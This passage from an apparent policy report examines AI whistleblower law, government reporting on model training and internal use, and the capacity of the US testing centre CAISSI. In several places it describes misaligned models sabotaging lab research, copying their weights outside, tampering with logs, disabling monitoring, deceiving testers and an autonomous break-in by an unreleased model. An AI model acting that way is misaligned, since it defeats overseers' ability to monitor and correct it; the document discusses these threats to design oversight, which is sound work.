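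OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

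The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model and wrote that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

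Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company whose secrets are worth billions has good reason to enforce its rules on information, and may legitimately keep the details of a personnel case private. But employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell how to avoid the same treatment, and may decide that any contact with outside auditors is risky.

SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is complete. METR is a private organisation, so it is not one of the recipients the law names. The law might have protected him for raising a catastrophic danger with his managers, but not for telling the auditor about it. This is a serious gap, because the outside investigators produced much of the public evidence about the break-in.

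Other employees resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* quotes sources who said his resignation was a large part of why three senators began work on a bipartisan safety bill. A confidential report to a state official would probably not have had that effect. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

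### How often insiders reveal wrongdoing

No good data exist on how often employees of AI companies detect or report dangers, but economists have studied who detects corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, about the same as the combined share of the two groups with a formal duty to look for fraud: auditors (10%) and the main financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

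Financial rewards made a large difference. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, they revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly after speaking up.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* reports a higher figure from Justice Department data, with whistleblower tips leading to about 70% of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, and the figure is a share of money, not cases. The figure is also weak evidence about the AI bill, which offers no rewards.

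These studies are also limited to frauds that came to light. At least one person knows about any fraud, whereas a misaligned model could deceive everyone at the company. The evidence supports the claim that insiders report things official watchdogs miss, but it doesn't show how often they would detect misalignment.

It does, however, suggest that the number and type of people who remain at a company matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 employees see a warning sign. Five work on safety, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it to an official. The other 15 each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one reports it. The table assumes that losing legal protection halves each person's chance of reporting.

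| Situation | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| All 20 stay and have protection | 76% |
| All 20 stay, but only the safety staff have protection | 72% |
| All 20 stay without protection | 49% |
| The safety staff leave, and the other 15 have protection | 26% |
| The safety staff leave, and the other 15 have no protection | 14% |

Limiting legal protection to safety staff does little harm as long as they stay. If they leave, the company loses its most likely witnesses, and the law does not protect the employees who remain. Colleagues also influence one another, so one dismissal could silence a whole team.

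In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If enough people followed his advice, the companies might struggle to build their most dangerous systems. Those who left could speak more freely about what they had seen, but they wouldn't be there to see the next message board. Unless departures slow development considerably, losing those witnesses is a strong reason for at least some safety-minded staff to stay.

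### Secrets, espionage and mistaken alarms

Whistleblower protection does not delay a model's release, so it does little harm in a race with China. The main competitive objection is that it could expose trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges that legislators must weigh useful disclosures against companies' legitimate interest in keeping those secrets. An employee who describes a safety failure may have to explain how the company trained the model, and a competitor could use that information.

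The laws limit this risk by protecting disclosures to officials and managers. They don't protect an engineer who gives training methods to a competitor. Closing the official channels could even increase leaks, because a worried employee who can't safely go to a regulator may go to a journalist instead.

Foreign espionage is a more serious concern. A spy does not need a whistleblower law to steal secrets, but could try to steal the documents that honest employees send to the government. The federal bill would protect disclosures to any member of Congress, and few congressional offices are equipped to guard a frontier developer's technical secrets. A better law could direct sensitive technical material to one secure federal office and let other recipients have a summary. That restriction would be well worth having in a rivalry scenario, and it would do little harm in a misalignment scenario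 as long as the office had staff who could understand the reports.

Employees will sometimes be wrong. They may misread an experiment or not know that a colleague has already fixed the problem. But a mistaken report usually takes some hours to investigate, which is a much smaller burden than a delayed release. Requiring employees to have a reasonable belief filters out some bad reports without requiring proof that only the company has. New York's courts can also make an employee pay the employer's legal fees if the employee's lawsuit had no basis in law or fact.

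Employers have a stronger complaint about people who could misuse the law to protect their jobs. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could file a report first to make the dismissal harder to defend. The employer could still rebut the presumption with evidence, such as earlier written warnings, but managers might keep some bad employees to avoid a lawsuit. That would do much less harm than losing an accurate warning about a misaligned model.

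### After preemption

If Congress overrode the state AI laws without replacing their whistleblower rules, it would remove the protection that California and Illinois have written for frontier developers' staff. The states' general employment laws would probably survive because they apply to every industry, but they would protect less. California's general law covers reports of illegal conduct. A company that ignores its safety framework today violates SB 53, so the general law protects any employee who reports it. Without SB 53, the company would only be breaking a promise, and the employee could lose protection even though the whistleblower law hadn't changed. Employees in New York and Illinois would lose less because those states' general laws also cover dangers that are legal.

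A federal replacement could leave employees better off. The Grassley bill would cover contractors and protect warnings about dangers well below California's threshold of 50 deaths. But Congress would need to remove the requirement about an appropriate response and keep the states' ban on restrictive contracts. This is one of the politically easier safeguards to save. OnLabor notes that more than 30 senators from both parties belong to a caucus on whistleblower protection, and the bill's Republican sponsors include Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn.

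A legislature can restore the text of a law quickly (SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it), but a new whistleblower law can take years to work properly. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees who reported fraud at public companies. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the law led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress corrected this in 2010, and the Supreme Court did not confirm until 2014 that the law also covered contractors' employees.

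Employees' confidence may take even longer to recover, because they judge the risk of speaking up partly by what happened to colleagues who did. A new statute would not bring back the people who had left, and those who stayed would have to risk their jobs to find out whether it protected them. If the most dangerous models arrive within a few years, a gap in protection could last for most of the time when a warning would be useful.

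## Government access to information on training and internal use

An official can judge an employee's warning better if the government already knows what the company is training and how it uses its unreleased models. From late 2023 until January 2025, a federal order required developers to report some of this. Officials now depend mainly on voluntary agreements and summaries the companies write.

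### Harm before release

Before releasing a new model, a developer usually trains it on a large body of data, trains it further to carry out tasks, and tests it, sometimes with its protections switched off. Employees may then use the model for programming and research for some time before release, and the company may never release it. A rule that applies only at release therefore takes effect after training, testing and any earlier internal use, and it never applies to a model the company doesn't release.

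METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that an AI model can endanger outsiders before it has any customers, unlike cars and toys, which can be tested just before sale because they mainly endanger the customer. Thieves could steal the model's weights, and employees could misuse it. The third danger, and the only one that comes from misalignment, is that agents with aims of their own could sabotage the company's research, copy their weights to outside computers or persuade people to help them. METR also pointed out that training a model is harder to undo than using it, because thieves can still take the weights after the company stops using the model. It still considered tests before release necessary, but also wanted companies to test before wide internal use, monitor their own agents and publish the policies they follow.

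METR's argument was based on what such agents might do. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, has since provided a real example. Arnold and Llerena call it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. They expect more such incidents, because developers will usually be the first to use their own best models and may run them with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of what the models can do.

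AI systems also do a growing share of the developers' own research, which gives a misaligned model more ways to do harm. A model that writes training code, selects data or grades another model's answers can influence its successor. If it has a hidden aim, it could try to pass that aim on or weaken the tools staff use to monitor both models. Staff are less likely to notice this as they delegate more of the work and check less of it.

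Faster research widens the gap between what a company has and what outsiders know about. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. If AI doubles the speed of research, the company makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six. Officials who study only released models would fall further behind, even if no company became more secretive.

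There is little evidence about how models behave in ordinary internal use. Most of the known incidents happened during hacking tests, in which the developers had asked the models to break into something. A model used to fix software may misbehave much less often, but outsiders have no figures to show this.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Developers had to report:

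- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights of finished models, and how they guarded them
- the results of adversarial tests, and what they had done to make the models safer

Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 29 days at 40% of full speed. Anyone with the hardware to finish a run of that size in about a month therefore had to declare the hardware, even if they had not announced a model.

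The order was partly aimed at misalignment. Most of the tests that developers had to report concerned misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but some checked whether a model could copy itself and spread. The government's definition of a covered model also mentioned the ability to evade human control through deception.

The Commerce Department collected the first round of information through a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would email the department about any training runs and clusters above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. The department would send detailed questions, which companies would have to answer within 30 days. They would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any further questions. A company with nothing left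 to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and require a combined 5,000 hours of work from them a year.

Under this system, officials could have learned about a large training run up to six months before it began. They would have learned about unexpected events more slowly. In 2026, for example, the summer notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. Officials would also have had to rely on the companies' answers. The Defense Production Act lets the government inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposed rule did not set up inspections.

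AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November of that year. Two months later, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, as a note in the U.S. Code records. This removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out, and the quarterly reports never began.

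Of the five safeguards, this is the clearest case of repeal, because a binding federal duty existed and had already produced information. It is also one of the easier losses to reverse, because the Defense Production Act does not depend on Biden's order. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, a president could send out a new survey without a new law. The survey could ask about training runs since January 2025, although companies may not have kept comparable records.

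### What governments receive now

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Developers' safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model gets round human oversight during internal use. These duties are more relevant to misalignment than most of what the federal order required. However, the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and can report less by assessing less. The law also doesn't require developers to tell the state when they start a training run.

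Illinois limits what the state can do with such information. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of what they learn about internal use, since the federal government is usually best placed to act on it. An assessment might describe deceptive behaviour that falls short of a reportable incident. They think this information is much less useful if it stays "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The limits presumably protect trade secrets, but allowing sharing only with a secure federal office could also protect them.

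Preemption could remove these state duties even if Congress left other AI rules alone. The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to keep states from regulating AI development, and training and internal use are central parts of development.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or after the developer knows that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission can hear about a model before its training ends. It can then request documents and evaluate the model. But the Act generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, and a model that a company uses only internally may never reach it. The requirement therefore gives good early notice of future products but poor notice of models that stay inside the company. American officials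 could also benefit, because the Act allows the Commission to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena note.

| Arrangement | What the government learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 and the proposed rule (no longer in force) | Training runs above 10^26 operations, clusters, security, test results | Up to six months before a run, then every quarter |
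| California, SB 53 | The developer's summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule |
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations, and more on request | Within two weeks |
| EO 14409 | A model's hacking ability | When a developer volunteers the model |

Voluntary arrangements cover some of the rest. The Congressional Research Service's explanation of EO 14409, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, says companies that take part may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results", and warns of gaps if major developers decline. The six companies in the White House accord have also promised to form internal teams by 31 December to monitor model safety, as Stan reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard,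 2026) reports that the auditors' findings will go to a committee of each company's own board. The accord also concedes that "it may make sense to codify these steps", so the signatories have not ruled out a legal duty.

Private organisations collect information too. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control at each AI company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. This suits internal use because the danger depends on a company's monitoring and security as much as on any single model. But METR has to ask the companies for the information, and they can refuse.

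### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would make the government rely less on what companies write about themselves. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

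According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft that followed would embed government evaluators in the companies to test models against government standards before the companies used them internally, and again before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into development, and to keep humans in meaningful control. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

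An evaluator who worked on site could test the version of a model that employees were using, read its activity logs and ask an engineer what a strange entry meant. A quarterly summary might omit that entry or mention it two months later. But a model that tampered with the logs could mislead on-site evaluators along with the company's staff, and evaluators who spend years among the same colleagues may become reluctant to criticise them. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can be stationed at one power plant.

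Testing a model before internal use slows the company's research, while testing before release does not. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research and the company has to wait 30 days to use it. The wait sets the company back by 30 days of work at the old speed, or 15 days at the new speed. If the model would make research five times as fast, the lasting delay is 24 days. In a rivalry scenario, this is a serious disadvantage. In a misalignment scenario, the delayed research is also where a misaligned model could do the most damage.

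Congress could avoid most of the delay by letting evaluators watch a model from its first day of internal use without requiring the company to get their approval before using it. Evaluators might miss some harm in the first days, but they would still see far more than officials see now.

The draft's timetable is a more serious problem. Most measures would take effect after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. For more than a year, the Secretary could order a company to stop using a dangerous model but would have no reliable way of learning that it existed. A short reporting duty based on the 2024 proposal could start much sooner and fill part of that gap.

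### What officials cannot do without the information

Suppose a company plans to train a model with ten times the computing power of any earlier model. Without a reporting duty, officials may see that it has bought chips and electricity, but not whether they are for one large training run, many small experiments or serving customers. Officials cannot ask how the company will contain the model, or arrange for specialists to examine it, because they don't know training has begun. They may first hear about the model from an employee, someone it has harmed or the company's own announcement.

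Once several such models exist, officials need to know which company deserves the most attention. Published safety frameworks help only a little, because they describe how companies plan to manage risk, and each company chooses its own tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A government that asked all 12 what share of their agents' actions they monitor could quickly identify the one with the weakest controls.

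Officials also need a way to check what companies tell them, and data on computing clusters can help. In a simplified example, a cluster with a maximum of 10^20 operations per second could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 40% of that rate, it would perform about 3.1 × 10^26. If the company reported one training run of 2 × 10^26, about 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be unexplained. The company might have used them for experiments or customers' requests, but they would also be enough for a second reportable run. An official who knew only about the reported run would have no reason to ask about the other operations.

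International limits depend on all of this information. If the United States and China considered a cap on the size of training runs, or on the use of AI to build more capable AI, American negotiators would need to know which American companies were already over the cap and how to show China that those companies had stopped. They would also need comparable evidence from China, which American reporting rules cannot supply. But the United States could not make a credible offer without knowing what its own companies were doing, and China would have little reason to accept inspections that the United States could not match.

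### Computing power as a trigger

Critics of these rules object that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power for each answer. A count of training operations omits that additional computing power. Developers also find ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power. If the amount needed halved each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, well below the American thresholds.

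The wording of a threshold can create loopholes too. The Commerce Department's definition of training included later fine-tuning, but its threshold applied to a "training run". A company that trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each might have argued that neither stage counted, although they totaled 1.2 × 10^26. California and New York avoid this problem by including later modifications in the total.

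The objection is even stronger for misalignment, because the number of operations does not indicate a model's goals. Two models could use the same amount of computing power even if only one of them would deceive its developer.

Even so, the amount of computing power used in training can be a reasonable way to choose which companies to question. A company knows roughly what that amount will be before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to answer some questions but can continue training and release the model on time. A licensing rule could delay the same model for months. A low threshold therefore suits a light duty to report, while a rule that blocks a model needs better evidence of danger.

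The larger risk is that a dangerous model falls below the threshold. The 2023 order let the Commerce Secretary update the threshold, but that solves only part of the problem. A better rule would add a second trigger based on how a company uses a model. For example, it could require developers to report any model, whatever its size, that conducts AI research with little human review. Companies might disagree about what counts as little review, but the rule would cover the internal use that matters most for misalignment.

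### Protecting the reports and using them

A government file on every frontier developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern that EO 14409 could lead sensitive details about models to accumulate in federal systems. METR acknowledges that secrecy gives an unreleased model some protection, since thieves may not know it is worth stealing.

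The risk depends on what the government collects. The 2023 order required developers to report who held a model's weights and how they were protected, but not to hand over the weights. A spy who stole those reports might learn where the large clusters were and which company had the weakest security. That would be damaging, but it would not give the spy a working model. A September 2025 bill would have gone much further by requiring developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refused to take part would have been fined at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

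Copying weights to a government computer gives foreign thieves a second target and a misaligned model a second place from which to escape. Evaluators who work on the company's own systems can examine a model without creating another copy, which is a strong practical argument for that part of the SAFE AI Act. A sensible minimum for reports would be the size and dates of training runs, a description of internal use, test results and a short account of security. The company could keep the details of its training methods to itself unless officials had a specific reason to ask.

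The hardest objection to answer is that officials may not be able to use the information they receive. Arnold and Llerena warn that if assessments of internal use go to a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of the reporting and gets little benefit. California sends its summaries to an office that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. An official without training who read that a model "sometimes disabled monitoring during long tasks" could not tell whether this was a minor software fault or an early sign of misalignment.

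Some uses of company reports need little expertise. Officials can count large training runs, notice a missed deadline, or see that a company's answers have changed since the last quarter. Investigators can also go back to old reports after an incident, even if nobody understood them when they arrived. However, to stop a dangerous model in time, a government needs people who can recognise the danger from the report or quickly call on outside specialists.

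### Knowing the size of the lead

The same information is useful to officials who worry mainly about China. The Commerce Department justified its proposed rule on grounds of defence and international competitiveness. It wanted to know how many American companies could build advanced models, whether the government needed to stimulate their development, and which models were secure enough for military products. The repeal, which was meant to make American AI more competitive, ended a system that would have helped the government measure that competitiveness.

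A government also needs this information to decide how much delay it can accept. If officials think their country is six months ahead when it is only one month ahead, they may require tests that delay it long enough to lose its lead. If they underestimate the lead, they may reject tests that would do little harm to the country's position.

Public releases can misrepresent the American lead over China. Suppose American companies keep their best models for internal use for four months, Chinese companies release theirs at once, and each Chinese release matches an American one from three months earlier. The public record shows a three-month gap, but the real gap is seven months. American officials would need intelligence to learn how long Chinese companies hold their models back, but they could ask American companies for the same information.

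## Government expertise and the time it takes to rebuild

A government that receives test results, incident reports and warnings from employees still needs people who can interpret them. In the United States, many of those people work at CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), before taking its current name. No statute sets out its duties, so an administration can weaken it without repealing a law.

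### What a government needs to examine a model

Institutional capacity here means the ability to examine frontier models and act on the results. It has six main parts. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the cases discussed below.

| Part | Time to lose it | Time to regain it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Days, if they are dismissed or resign together | About a year for a first team of 30 |
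| Secure computing | Months, if the money stops | 18 months or more for a new high-security site |
| Working relations with developers | Days | Months, if the companies are willing |
| Test methods | Months, as models outgrow them | Months to two years for each set of tests |
| Records for comparison | Immediately, for each model nobody tests | Sometimes never |
| Reputation for independence | Weeks | Years |

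Staff matter most because they build and maintain everything else. A tester has to notice when a model failed a task only because the question was faulty, or passed it by finding a shortcut. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check for such problems. It budgets about $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads and a salary of about $195,000, which is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Senior researchers would cost more.

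Some tests require the government to run a model on its own machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for a much larger CAISI, suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than a company uses for training. The site would be hard to secure because it would have to withstand attacks by a hostile state, so the proposal calls for planning to begin years before anyone needs it. Until the site exists, the government can test on developers' systems, but only with their cooperation.

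New tests also take time. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI, a private company. They released the questions 20 months after announcing their partnership in February 2025, although they probably did not work on them the whole time. The Institute for Progress expects finished tests to last for years before they need major changes. That seems optimistic for tests of misalignment, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

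Test records are the hardest part to replace. UK AISI's tests go back to November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it can compare a new model with several earlier generations. A government that stopped testing for a year could fill the gap later only if developers had kept the old models and gave it access.

A testing team's reputation for independence affects whether other people believe its results. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became the British institute, said it was needed because, without a neutral tester, companies would be "marking their own homework". People would have the same reason to doubt a government team that softened its findings to please a minister or a company.

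### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's working budget at $15 million by including a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the higher figure and reports that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. By either count, the United States spends much less than Britain on examining AI models, though it has most of the leading developers.

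The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year, enough for the minimal version. A bill that the House science committee considered in June would authorise $20 million and write the centre's duties into law.

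The centre's leadership changed even faster than its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director has been filling in. The Associated Press reports other departures.

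The centre stopped publishing most of its work in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes White House officials ordering a pause in public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order on testing. The officials feared that criminals or hostile states could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for withholding some details, since a published weakness can help an attacker, but a poor one for withholding a finding that a model deceived its testers, which would help an attacker little.

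The pause was only partial. In July the centre and the British institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan calls for such research.

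Republicans have objected too. In June, Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that its experts had earned the trust of the leading developers, and that its published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Someone who cares only about competing with China therefore has good reason to want a strong centre, and closing it would save less than a fifth of the price of one F-35 fighter.

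Competition with China does not explain all of this. According to the available accounts, Burns was removed because of a quarrel with his former employer, and publishing was paused for fear of misuse. The low budget predates both. Still, an administration that saw misalignment as the main danger would probably not have left its main testing centre without a permanent director during the summer of the Hugging Face break-in.

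### Moving closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

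A good argument for the move is that it could give the centre more influence. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Transformer reports that the centre's tests of one of them, days earlier, seem to have had little influence on the decision. The president's senior advisers and several business leaders had far more. An expert who works near those advisers has a better chance of being heard, and some people told the Associated Press that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. Even a less independent centre might prevent more harm if officials listened to it.

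Britain has also chosen to put its institute close to the head of government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in July 2026 a minister confirmed that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. An institute can therefore be close to the head of government and still do serious testing. But the British institute has much more money and still publishes its results, so outsiders can notice if its conclusions suddenly start to favour the government or a company.

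The evidence that closer ties to the White House bring the centre more money is weak so far. The $27 million request came before the release of Mythos in April 2026, and the Commerce Secretary invited the two White House officials to help manage the centre at about the time of that release. The closer ties therefore probably did not cause the increase. Gizmodo reports that Cairncross was also one of the officials who ordered the pause in publication, which is a bad sign for the centre's independence under his supervision.

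Independence is especially valuable for tests of misalignment. The president wants American companies to lead, and a finding that a leading American model deceives its testers would embarrass both the company and the White House. Outsiders could not repeat the test without access to the model. If they knew that an adviser had to approve the result, a favorable report would do little to reassure them.

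Keeping the centre fully inside the Commerce Department would not guarantee accountability either. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) quotes Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, saying that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. In Britain, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee waited almost two months for the AI Security Institute to respond to a meeting request, and then got a date when members were away. Wherever the centre is located, a law that gave its director a fixed term and required it to publish its main findings, with security details removed, would be a better protection.

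### Cuts in the rest of the government

CAISI relies on other agencies for knowledge it lacks, such as how a weapon works or how an attacker would enter a power station's network. Many of those agencies have shrunk. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, said that about 317,000 employees would leave the federal government that year and about 68,000 would join. The net loss of 249,000 is roughly a tenth of the civilian workforce.

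These official figures count people, not skills, and most of those who left did not work on AI. The figures may therefore overstate the loss of expertise relevant to misalignment, or understate it if the best technical staff found it easiest to get other jobs. The American Institute of Physics science policy bulletin *THE WEEK OF AUG 24, 2026* (2026) reported that federal job protections would weaken in September. This change may matter more for experts' independence, because people who are easier to dismiss take a bigger risk when they tell a superior something unwelcome.

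### How long rebuilding has taken

People often cite the Office of Technology Assessment as a warning about closing expert bodies. Congress created it in 1972 to study new technologies, and it produced about 750 reports, at a cost of about $22 million a year, before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so an ordinary budget vote could have reopened it at any time. House appropriators proposed $6 million to reopen it in 2019, but the final budget didn't include the money. The Government Accountability Office now does some similar work.

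The office is still closed after 31 years, and Congress has never seriously tried to rebuild it. This shows that the wait for a political decision can last much longer than the rebuilding itself, particularly when the benefits of expertise are hard for voters to see. Because no serious attempt was made, the long closure is not evidence that rebuilding would have been slow.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) gives a better reason to expect slow rebuilding. They interviewed weapons designers and argue that much of the designers' skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from colleagues and cannot fully write it down. If a generation of designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the work even with all the documents.

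Britain took almost six years to build its first atomic bomb, from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first bomb in a little over two years. Lost know-how explains only part of the difference, because money and the need to produce plutonium also slowed Britain down.

AI testers also learn much of their judgement from experience, such as when to suspect that a model is only pretending to fail. But their expertise is easier to rebuild than expertise in nuclear weapons design, because hundreds of people test AI models at companies, universities and nonprofit organisations, while almost nobody outside a government laboratory can practise designing a nuclear weapon. A government that lost its testers could hire some of these people, if they were willing to come.

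The UK institute shows how fast a government can build expertise. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. By September the team had over 50 years of experience in frontier AI, a tenfold increase in 11 weeks, according to Computer Weekly. Seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported 150 years. The institute was testing models by November, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, as AISI reported at the time. It now has more than 100 technical staff.

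Governments can sometimes build the expertise to test frontier models quickly. One government started testing them within about five months of appointing someone to lead the work. A team's total years of experience overstate its progress, because the total rises as soon as someone is hired, before the team has run any tests.

Britain's taskforce had unusual advantages. The prime minister backed it, it started with £100 million, a data team in the prime minister's office helped with computing, and developers promised what its first report calls "deep model access". Even so, Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the hardest part was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because companies offered more money, prestige and opportunities to learn.

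A country rebuilding after cuts would have more trouble recruiting. Applicants to CAISI know that one director lasted four days. But the centre still exists and has some highly regarded people. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Rebuilding around such people would be much faster than starting again after they had left.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal allows at least 18 months to reach full strength, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing site under construction. Together with Britain's experience, this suggests that a well-funded government could run basic tests within about six months and carry out most of the work within two years. Building a good series of records and restoring its reputation could take longer.

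### Risk during the gap

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a serious event, such as a misaligned model escaping and causing great damage. If rebuilding takes T years, the chance of at least one event in that time is 1 − 0.98^T. The table also shows what happens if the yearly chance doubles each year as models become more capable.

| Time to rebuild | Chance if the yearly risk stays at 2% | Chance if the yearly risk doubles each year |
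|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.3% | 0.3% |
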